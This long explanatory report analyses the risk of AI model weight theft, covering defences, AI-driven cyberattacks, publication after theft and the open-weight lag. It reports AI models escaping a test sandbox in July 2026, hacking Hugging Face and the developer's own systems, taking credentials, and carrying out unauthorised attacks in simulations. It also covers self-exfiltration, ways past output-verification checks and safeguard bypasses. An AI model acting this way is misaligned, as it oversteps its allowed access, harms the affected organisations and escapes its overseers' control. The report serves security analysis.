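The 187.5 days from the earlier formula should be multiplied by about 45 rather than 200. The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can replace any token with any other, which allows about 16 bits of stolen data per token. Brown and colleagues assume a more cautious thief, who sends about 3.6 bits per token. The checks would cut this to 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16). The compressed theft would then take about 8,400 days, or 23 years, and would succeed about 0.02% of the time.

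*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) later found that an attacker could roughly double the remaining room, reducing the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold. By the same reasoning, the theft would still take more than 11 years. The checks could therefore be considerably weaker than first reported and still make this route useless if the service sends only text. The experiments did not cover images, speech or video.

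These checks also force the thief to alter many more answers to steal the same amount of data, whereas an egress limit only spreads the same number of altered answers over more days. The checks therefore raise the thief's total risk even if detection is proportional to the number of altered answers.

The scheme works only if the checking server, the logs, the choice of which answers to check and the seeds all stay out of the thief's reach. That is hard to ensure if the thief has already taken over the inference server, though the checking server can be slower and much more isolated because no customer is waiting for it. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme as a step from SL3 towards SL4, to be used alongside other defences. They leave open how a developer should combine many slightly suspicious tokens into a decision to act, because a thief might send the data through one account, many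 accounts or many machines. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses detection with a type of statistical test that a defender can consult at any moment, without fixing the sample size in advance.

One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, which has begun to apply the idea. The company reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all of its internal token traffic cryptographically, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. Its update gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the prototype may check only a small part of the traffic.

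### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights themselves. The first is further training that makes a model harder to compress. It increased the compressed size by only 3–10%, which would lengthen a 187.5-day theft by at most 19 days. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement.

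They were most optimistic about the third, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to some of the weights in each copy to record when and at which data centre that copy was in use. In the experiment, adding a mark to one layer of a model took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

That test is much milder than a real theft would be. The team's method of recovering a compressed model used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the test, and the paper reports no test of whether the mark survives compression. The team also didn't try to remove the mark on purpose. The mark would probably remain if a thief took the whole file and left it unchanged, but it might not if the thief compressed the model and then recovered it, as the rest of the paper describes.

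A watermark also changes nothing in the formula. The fear of being traced might deter an employee, but a foreign intelligence service may not care. A watermark mainly helps later, when someone tries to trace a copy in circulation.

The table compares the defences for the compressed text-only theft, using the paper's constant daily risk.

| Defence | Input it changes | Days needed | Chance of success |
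|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 187.5 | 83% |
| Training against compression, at its best | *c* | 206 | 81% |
| Monitoring ten times as likely to catch the thief each day | *p* | 187.5 | 15% |
| Identity checks that leave the thief a tenth of the accounts | *N* | 1,875 | 15% |
| Checking answers, after the doubling of the thief's room | *s* | 4,200 | 1.5% |
| Checking answers, as first reported | *s* | 8,400 | 0.02% |
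| Forensic watermark | None | 187.5 | 83% |

The tenfold improvements in monitoring and identity checks are only examples, and the table does not include their costs. Still, it suggests that a developer gains more by controlling what leaves the server than by altering the weights.

### Thefts the formula leaves out

The formula applies when a thief has to copy the file from one server over one network connection. File size is only a minor inconvenience to someone who can carry a drive out of the building. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. But its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the Mythos Preview report defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition could include many ordinary engineers as well as trained spies.

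The formula also leaves out spare copies. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an employee with valid credentials who copies a whole checkpoint from a development machine to outside storage. A company may also think an encrypted backup is safe and store it somewhere with looser limits on outgoing data. A thief who copies the backup then needs only the key, which is too short for any such limit to slow down.

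A model usually runs at several sites. A developer that rents chips in other companies' data centres, as *CloakLM* describes, has to send the weights to each of them, and every site has its own connection, monitoring and staff. If one site has no egress limit, a thief can take the weights from there, and the figures for the best-protected site no longer apply. An analyst should therefore estimate *T* and *p* for each place that holds the weights and treat these places as separate branches of an attack tree, with the thief free to choose the weakest.

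For the thefts it covers, the formula gives the chance that the last step in the earlier chain of attack succeeds. In that chain, 12% of operations reached the weights. About 10% of all operations would end in theft if the last step succeeded 83% of the time, and about 2% if it succeeded 15% of the time.

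## AI systems as attackers

A human thief has limited skill, time and patience. An AI system that can break into networks relaxes all three limits, which changes most of the inputs to a model of theft risk. The developer's own AI system might also be the thief, because it runs inside the developer's defences.

### Where AI enters the calculation

AI can add attackers, because people who could never have broken into a well-run company can now have a program do much of the work. Each attacker can also make more attempts, since an attempt costs less and needs less attention. Each step of an attack may also be more likely to succeed. The table shows how these changes combine, starting from five groups that each try the three-step attack once a year and succeed 6% of the time. The sizes of the changes are made up.

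| What AI changes | Operations a year | Chance of success per operation | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6% | 27% |
| Twice as many attackers | 10 | 6% | 46% |
| Each step a quarter more likely to succeed | 5 | 12% | 46% |
| Twice as many attackers, each trying twice | 20 | 6% | 71% |
| All of these | 20 | 12% | 92% |

A small improvement at every step has the same effect as doubling the number of attackers, because it applies three times.

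These figures assume that the operations are independent, but AI makes independence less likely. If 20 groups use the same two or three AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the extra attackers raise the chance of at least one theft by less than the table suggests.

### The nine risk models of December 2025

Murray and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to estimate these effects, building nine models of cyberattacks from the steps in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They measured AI ability with the benchmarks Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws of the kind that companies pay people to report.

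Solving a benchmark task is very different from attacking a company, so the team used expert judgement to connect the two. Experts estimated each input, such as the number of attackers, for an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Repeating this for increasingly hard tasks linked each benchmark score to a value for every input. Human experts made these estimates only for the ransomware model. Language models made them for the full set of risk models, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

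AI as capable as the best systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it much further. No single input explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Among the 14 types of attack step, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Someone stealing weights has little reason to do damage but does need to send data out, which was not among the three. If that pattern holds for weight theft, AI helps more at the start of an attack than at the end.

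The estimates may well be too low. The language models tended to give lower figures than the human experts, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. The estimates were also based on the best systems of 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year, and newer models have since exceeded that rate.

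An analyst can update the nine models by entering a newer system's scores on the two benchmarks. But once AI systems solve every task in those benchmarks, the estimated risk stops rising even if they keep improving, and someone has to find harder tasks and ask the experts again.

### The December 2026 network test

To test AI systems in conditions closer to a real attack, AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has the systems try to take them over from start to finish. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

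AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had gained this control in every completed run, without human help. The table combines that result with figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

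| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All 12 runs succeeded, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78% against this network, at the 95% confidence level. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional with several weeks to spare, has a budget of $10,000, enough for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for five. On cost alone, almost anyone could now afford an intrusion that would recently have needed a skilled team.

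AISI's test conditions were easier than those a real attacker would face. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions that customers use. The range's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to alarms. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an error in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off, for technical reasons.

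An OC2 attacker would therefore need either a way past OpenAI's safeguards or another model of similar ability. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, whose safeguards a user can remove. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on the older, easier range, and a long attempt cost as little as $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the seven-month gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. But AISI warned that its comparison did not show whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that closed models made from the spring of 2026.

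Someone who stole Astra's weights could immediately use the model to attack other developers. The first theft could therefore make later ones more likely, an effect that a model of leak risk leaves out if it treats each developer's chance of theft as independent.

### What the test implies for a developer's network

Zero Energy differs considerably from the network of OpenAI or Anthropic. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. But the range also had no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems, so in some ways it was probably harder to attack than a real company. A human guiding the model, or a bigger budget, might also have improved the model's results.

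The lack of a security team in AISI's test may matter most. Suppose a team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours would then have an 11% chance of going undetected, compared with 45% for one that takes 15.4 hours and 76% for one that takes 5.3 hours. Faster attackers leave the defender less time to react, even if they are no better at hiding. The test can't be used to estimate the real hourly chance of detection, because nobody was watching for the models.

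The test also measures only control of a network, not theft of a model, so it covers roughly the first step of the earlier chain and part of the second. If AI raised the chance of success to 90% for each of these two steps, while the chance of getting the weights out stayed at 50%, the whole operation would succeed about 40% of the time instead of 6%. To return to 6%, the developer would have to cut the chance of getting the weights out to about 7%.

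That may be achievable, because even a more capable attacker can't shrink a file further than compression allows or send data faster than the hardware permits. But if software enforces the limit on outgoing data, an AI system that is good at finding software flaws may find a flaw in it. This strengthens RAND's case for enforcing the limits in hardware.

Other tests suggest that current models still fail at the hardest tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the categories are only a rough guide to difficulty. Its success rate at each of the three lower levels was at least double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so models may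 soon solve some Elite challenges too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Some safeguards were off, and the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. The models got out of the test environment, looked for the answers, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

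Between 11 and 13 July, the models gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They took passwords, keys, some private data and four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. In separate activity, models gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems, including access tokens for the service that manages the company's secrets.

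OpenAI's account does not list model weights among the things the models reached at either company. One private file they downloaded was 731 megabytes, about 1/5,000 the size of the 3.6-terabyte model in the formula for network theft. Afterwards OpenAI locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives, moved their checkpoints to restricted storage and removed copies from where researchers had kept them. So there had been copies in the research environment, though not necessarily in the part the models controlled.

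OpenAI was slow to react. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged strange activity from the same type of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that models had taken over an internal service. They made some repairs, and testing resumed two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. When a risk model includes a daily chance of detection, it should count only the alarms that lead someone to stop the thief, which excludes OpenAI's alarm of 27 June.

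*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, went beyond their security tests that summer and reached real systems. Most of the models in these cases got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### A model that leaks itself

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. Running doesn't in itself give a model access to its weights, which sit on an inference server. An AI agent's commands usually run on a separate machine, so the agent would have to break out of that machine and into the server. As far as is known, the models in the July intrusion were trying to get the answers to a test, not to copy their weights. But they showed the main abilities that self-exfiltration would require, including escaping from isolation, finding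 new flaws and moving data out.

No category on RAND's scale fits such an attacker. Most of the attackers on it start outside the developer's systems, whereas the developer's own model starts inside them, with computing power, tools and passwords the developer gave it. The nearest match is the OC3 insider, but RAND assumes that an insider is one employee who knows less about hacking than a crime syndicate. OpenAI's models worked as many agents at once, which left one another messages and shared what they found. They had an employee's access and at least some of a syndicate's skill, a combination rare among humans.

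Several defences against human insiders don't work against AI models. A developer can't run a background check on a model, and the threat of prison won't deter it. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data should still work, provided the model can't tamper with them. Developers also have good reasons to give models more access. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI used its own models to search its critical systems for weaknesses. This is sensible, but it requires letting a model look for the best ways to break in.

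A model can also cause a leak without taking anything. During the July events, models created connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. They also left behind the means to make new administrator passes, which a different model found and used. A human thief already on the network might have found them too.

An analyst could estimate the yearly rate of self-exfiltration as

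runs per year × chance that a run attempts it × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a year, the agent tries to take the weights in one task in a million, and 1% of those attempts succeed. That gives an expected 0.1 successful thefts a year, or about a 10% chance of at least one. All three inputs are guesses, and the frequency of attempts is the hardest to estimate because such a rare event may never appear in testing.

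Developers can influence that second number. OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and tools it uses in ChatGPT, and found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems. In the example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the yearly chance of self-exfiltration to 0.1%. But research tests often run without those protections, as they did in July. Later models may also break the rules more often. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

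The formula also treats the runs as independent, although they use the same model and one agent's discovery can help the rest. If one run succeeds, many others might therefore soon succeed too.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Developers can protect themselves by using the same AI abilities to find flaws in their own software, and they have the source code and permission to look. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

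AI can also watch for intruders. OpenAI already offers customers a tool in which a second model reviews risky actions. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July test runs the company examined. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model on its own machines to respond to the intrusion.

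The main argument that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do is that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to repair it without breaking anything. Security specialists quoted by CyberScoop describe "asymmetric benefits" for attackers, who can adopt AI without a large company's caution and bureaucracy.

A simple race shows how much repair time matters. Suppose that attackers would find a particular flaw at a rate of *a* per year and the defender at a rate of *d*, and that a repair takes *L* years. The chance that attackers find the flaw before the defender has repaired it is

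1 − [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*aL*)

The table starts with both rates at one per year and a repair time of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

| What AI makes ten times faster | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| The search, for both sides | 82% |
| The search for both sides, and the repair | 55% |
| The defender's search only | 18% |

If AI speeds up attackers' and defenders' searches for flaws equally, attackers gain unless repairs speed up as well. But a defender who gets the better model first can gain a great deal. Leading AI developers are unusually well placed to do this because they can use a new model on their own systems before selling it.

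The evidence so far doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders are winning. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. Software companies were then issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. So AI seems to have helped criminals mostly by making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which hurts careless organisations more than careful ones.

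That is mildly good news for a developer worried about ordinary criminals. It is less reassuring about states, which may be using AI to find unreported flaws. It also doesn't help much against self-exfiltration, because a developer testing its newest model has no better model to guard it with.

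## From a stolen copy to open circulation

AI may make thefts more frequent, but the consequences depend on whether the thief keeps the copy secret, sells it or publishes it. A risk model therefore needs separate probabilities for theft and for publication after a theft.

### Why thieves keep copies or publish them

A state that steals a model usually gains most by keeping the theft secret. It can train away the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be especially valuable, because a state that is behind in AI could use it to speed up its own research. Publishing the model would give it to the state's rivals and alert the developer to the break-in. Banerjee adds that publishing it would harm the state's diplomatic relations. Selling access to the public would also reveal the theft, and a state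 with fewer chips than the developer probably could not match the developer's prices.

States sometimes steal things in order to publish them. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic Party and arranged for their release. A state that wanted to damage American AI companies might do the same with their model weights. States also lose control of what they have stolen or built. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and within a month the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to spread.

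Criminals who steal a model for money can sell it or extort its developer. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but doubts that the market is large, because free open-weight models are only months behind. A buyer would presumably pay more for a copy that nobody else had, so a seller has a reason not to publish the model. An extortionist threatens to publish it, and must do so at least sometimes or later victims will not pay. Suppose criminals try extortion after half of their thefts, developers refuse to pay in 60% of those cases, and the criminals then carry out their threats. Criminals would then publish 30% of the models they stole.

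An insider or activist who believes that AI should belong to everybody steals a model to publish it. Other insiders steal for a foreign state or a criminal group, and an analyst should count those thefts under the state or group, since it decides what happens to the copy.

The next table puts illustrative numbers on these motives for one developer over one year.

| Thief | Chance of theft | Chance of publication after a theft | Chance of both |
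|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.20 | 2% | 0.004 |
| Criminals | 0.03 | 30% | 0.009 |
| Insiders and activists | 0.03 | 60% | 0.018 |
| Total | 0.26 | 12% | 0.031 |

On average, the developer would suffer a theft about every four years, but a stolen copy would be published only about every 32 years. States would commit 77% of the thefts, while criminals and insiders would account for 87% of the expected publications (0.027 of 0.031 a year).

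Nobody has measured the publication rates in the third column, and they can't be estimated from the known leaks, which are known only because the copies were published. The rate for states matters most because it applies to the most thefts. If 13.5% of the copies stolen by states became public instead of 2%, through deliberate release or a further leak, states would cause half of all publications.

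Different defences therefore prevent different harms.

| Change | Expected thefts a year | Expected publications a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.031 |
| Half as many thefts by states | 0.16 | 0.029 |
| Half as many thefts by criminals and insiders | 0.23 | 0.018 |

A developer worried about theft by a foreign government needs the expensive measures of SL4 and SL5. If it is more worried about the model becoming available to everyone, it gets most of the benefit from SL3, which limits what staff and crime syndicates can reach. Some measures, such as limits on outgoing data, reduce both risks. But "better security" could mean reducing the risk in either row of the table, and a developer that halved its expected thefts by concentrating on states would hardly change the risk of publication.

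### What a recipient still needs

Anyone who wants to run a leaked model needs enough fast memory to hold it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the 3.6-terabyte model in the formula for network theft would fill 45 of them, or 12 if the weights were stored at a quarter of full size. Few individuals own that many, though they could rent them.

The hardware needed to reach a given level of performance falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. These are newer, smaller models, however, and a leaked model stays the same size unless someone compresses it.

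The recipient also needs software to run the model. Free programs already run the common designs, but someone has to write the code for a new one. RAND noted that the weights may reveal the design, but a reader of Banerjee's essay objected that this depends on the file. A bare list of numbers is much harder to interpret than a file that labels each layer.

Each thief has to solve this problem alone until someone publishes the model. One skilled volunteer can then solve it for everybody, which is roughly what happened with LLaMA.

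### How copies multiply

LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers. About a week later a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest version on a laptop by storing each weight in about four bits. Within the month, university groups had trained LLaMA on the answers of OpenAI's models to make two chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, but anyone with a copy of LLaMA, leaked or not, could add these to it and obtain Vicuna. Meta could therefore have every copy of LLaMA removed from a website without removing the files needed to turn a saved copy into a better model.

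Altered versions of today's open-weight models are far more numerous. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags showing that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that its uploader advertised for offensive hacking. It left up the same user's other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3. The original developers had published the weights of these models on purpose, so Hugging Face has to decide whether an altered version breaks its rules. That decision would be easier for a stolen model, but the site would still have to recognise the model after someone had renamed, compressed or retrained it.

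A takedown works best in the first hours. Suppose each person who saves the file has a 1% chance of posting it again. If 50 people have saved it before the host removes it, there is a 61% chance that nobody reposts it. If 1,000 have, the chance of at least one repost is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A torrent has no central host that can remove the file.

Later takedowns can still reduce the number of users. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get a banned model, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run it, and American law can reach both, though services outside the United States are hard to reach. The article predicts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them. That seems right, but the people who kept using them would be the ones the ban is meant to stop.

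A watermark can help to trace a copy, if it survives what the thief does to the weights. Banerjee describes another kind of mark, a secret phrase that the developer trains the model to recognise. If a rival sells a suspiciously good model, the developer can type in the phrase and see whether the model gives the expected response, even if the rival keeps the weights private. Such a phrase might discourage a state from publishing or selling a stolen model, but it can't reveal a copy that the state uses only in secret.

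### How long the lead lasts

Publication of a stolen model matters less once people can legally download an equally capable one. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by checking when a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put open-weight models 93 days behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

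Other general measures give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 analysis. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

The lag in hacking ability, which matters more for this risk, seems to be longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 led the open models in that comparison, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI and Barry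 used different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

All these measurements start from the day customers could first use the closed model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief can take a model before its release, so the lead a developer loses to theft may be months longer than the published figures. But distillation may help open models catch up sooner with any model the developer sells.

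### The time lost to a leak

Suppose open models catch up *L* months after the developer finishes a closed model, and that until then the hazard rate of publication is a small constant, *h* per month. If the weights become public after *t* months, everyone gets the model's abilities *L* − *t* months early. The chance of publication in a short period d*t* is about *h* d*t*. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole lead gives

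expected early exposure = ∫₀ᴸ *h*(*L* − *t*) d*t* = *hL*²/2

A simpler calculation gives the same result. The chance that the model is published before open models catch up is about *hL*. Publication is equally likely at any point in that period, so on average it happens with *L*/2 months left. Multiplying the two gives an expected exposure of *hL*²/2. Doubling the lead quadruples the exposure, because thieves have twice as long to publish the model and the average time lost when they do also doubles.

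The earlier table's rate of 0.031 publications a year gives an *h* of about 0.0026 a month. For a model with a lead of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range, the expected exposure is 0.0026 × 6.5² / 2 = 0.055 months, or 1.7 days.

| Lead | Chance of publication before open models catch up | Average time lost if that happens | Expected early exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (general ability, December 2026) | 0.8% | 1.5 months | 0.4 days |
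| 6.5 months (hacking, October 2026) | 1.7% | 3.3 months | 1.7 days |
| 13 months | 3.4% | 6.5 months | 6.7 days |
| 26 months | 6.8% | 13 months | 27 days |

The last column averages very different outcomes. With a lead of 6.5 months, there is a 98.3% chance of no early exposure and a 1.7% chance of losing about three months. The second and third columns are more useful to someone worried about one very bad quarter.

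A constant *h* could also understate the exposure of models with long leads, because thieves may try harder to get a model that is far ahead of anything they can download. If *h* rises in proportion to *L*, doubling the lead makes the expected exposure eight times as large. An analyst who is more worried about secret use by a state can use the same formula, with *h* as the hazard of theft by that state and *L* as the time until its own developers catch up. With a 20% yearly chance of theft and a lead of 6.5 months, the expected exposure is about 12 days.

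The harm from losing a month depends on what defenders would have done with it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 software flaws in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to the public. If someone had published the weights of Mythos Preview after one month, defenders would have had about a fifth of that time.

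After finding a flaw, an attacker must still turn it into a working attack. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Extra months for repairs do little to protect people whose software stays unrepaired anyway.

### Whether containment is worth the effort

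The public argument is mostly about models that developers publish on purpose, but much of it applies to stolen ones too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the basic case for caution, that nobody can recall released weights and users can get past their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry should not publish dangerous abilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

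Both sides of the debate over open-weight models could point to the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company had turned to a Chinese open-weight model because a closed one refused to help. Later that month dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US government not to ban open weights, and OpenAI and Google later signed their letter. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban either. He wanted the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain level of ability before release. According to Mozilla, the government considered a ban and decided against it.

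Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, goes further and expects protecting weights to become less important as models improve, whereas RAND expects the opposite. Muffett started working with Unix, a computer operating system, in 1985. Its owner, AT&T, let universities have the source code under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies around for about 20 years, until Linux, a free alternative, made the secrecy pointless. Muffett sees the same pattern in AI and in the failed attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and films. Less than two years after a company's private model first leaked, people were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers for fun.

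The Unix comparison fits LLaMA well, since Meta also gave files to researchers and relied on a licence. It fits a model behind an API much less well, because a customer of Claude receives only answers, whereas universities needed the Unix source code for their research and everyone who buys a CD has the music. Cryptography is an even weaker parallel, because the US government was trying to contain a method. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that protesters printed the code for one such method on a T-shirt. A developer's research methods may be just as hard to contain, but a terabyte of weights is too large to spread that way.

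Unix also lost its value differently from a stolen model, because the programmers behind Linux wrote a new system instead of publishing AT&T's. In the formula's terms, AT&T reached the end of *L*. By Muffett's dates that took about two decades, whereas open AI models now catch up in months. Muffett is therefore right that today's weights will soon be worth little to a thief, but protecting them until then may still be worthwhile, particularly if the model could help people break into hospital computer systems. Students who read Unix code without permission did no comparable harm. Muffett's advice to give technology away and out-innovate everyone else may be a good way to win a market, but it doesn't address the danger of a stolen model being misused.

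In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that containment fails in the long run but still thinks delay is valuable. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. A government trying to contain a dangerous ability forever would need increasingly intrusive controls that worked less and less well. Toner would instead treat the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. Developers could lengthen it somewhat by keeping new models private. Toner admits that it may still be too short, and that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous.

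Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical about restrictions, which they think can gain a few months at most. They would rather put the effort into securing schools, hospitals and power grids, which protects them whoever the attacker is and whichever model is used. But they allow that limiting access might help in the short run. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case two years earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

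These writers disagree mainly about how much a few months matter and how much freedom to give up for them. Weight security is one of the less intrusive ways to gain that time, since it mostly restricts the developer's own staff and suppliers. It currently protects a lead of perhaps three to seven months on models that customers can use, and a longer lead on models that developers keep private.

Restricting open models would make the theft of closed ones matter more. If a ban lengthened the lag in hacking ability from 6.5 months to 26, the expected exposure from leaks would rise sixteenfold, from 1.7 days to 27, even if thieves tried no harder. A government that restricted open models would therefore also have to make closed ones much harder to steal.

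## Forecasts and what the record can support

The 20% yearly chance of theft by states in those examples was made up. Some forecasters have published their own numbers, but on different questions, and many of the answers come from a handful of people. The most detailed numbers accompany AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

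### AI 2027's security forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on security, follows an invented American developer, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to the end of 2027. Dean kept RAND's five classes of attacker but put a number on "likely", which RAND had not quantified. For example, a developer reaches weights security level 3 (WSL3) if it has a 95% chance of stopping a crime syndicate or insider from stealing its best model's weights in under two months.

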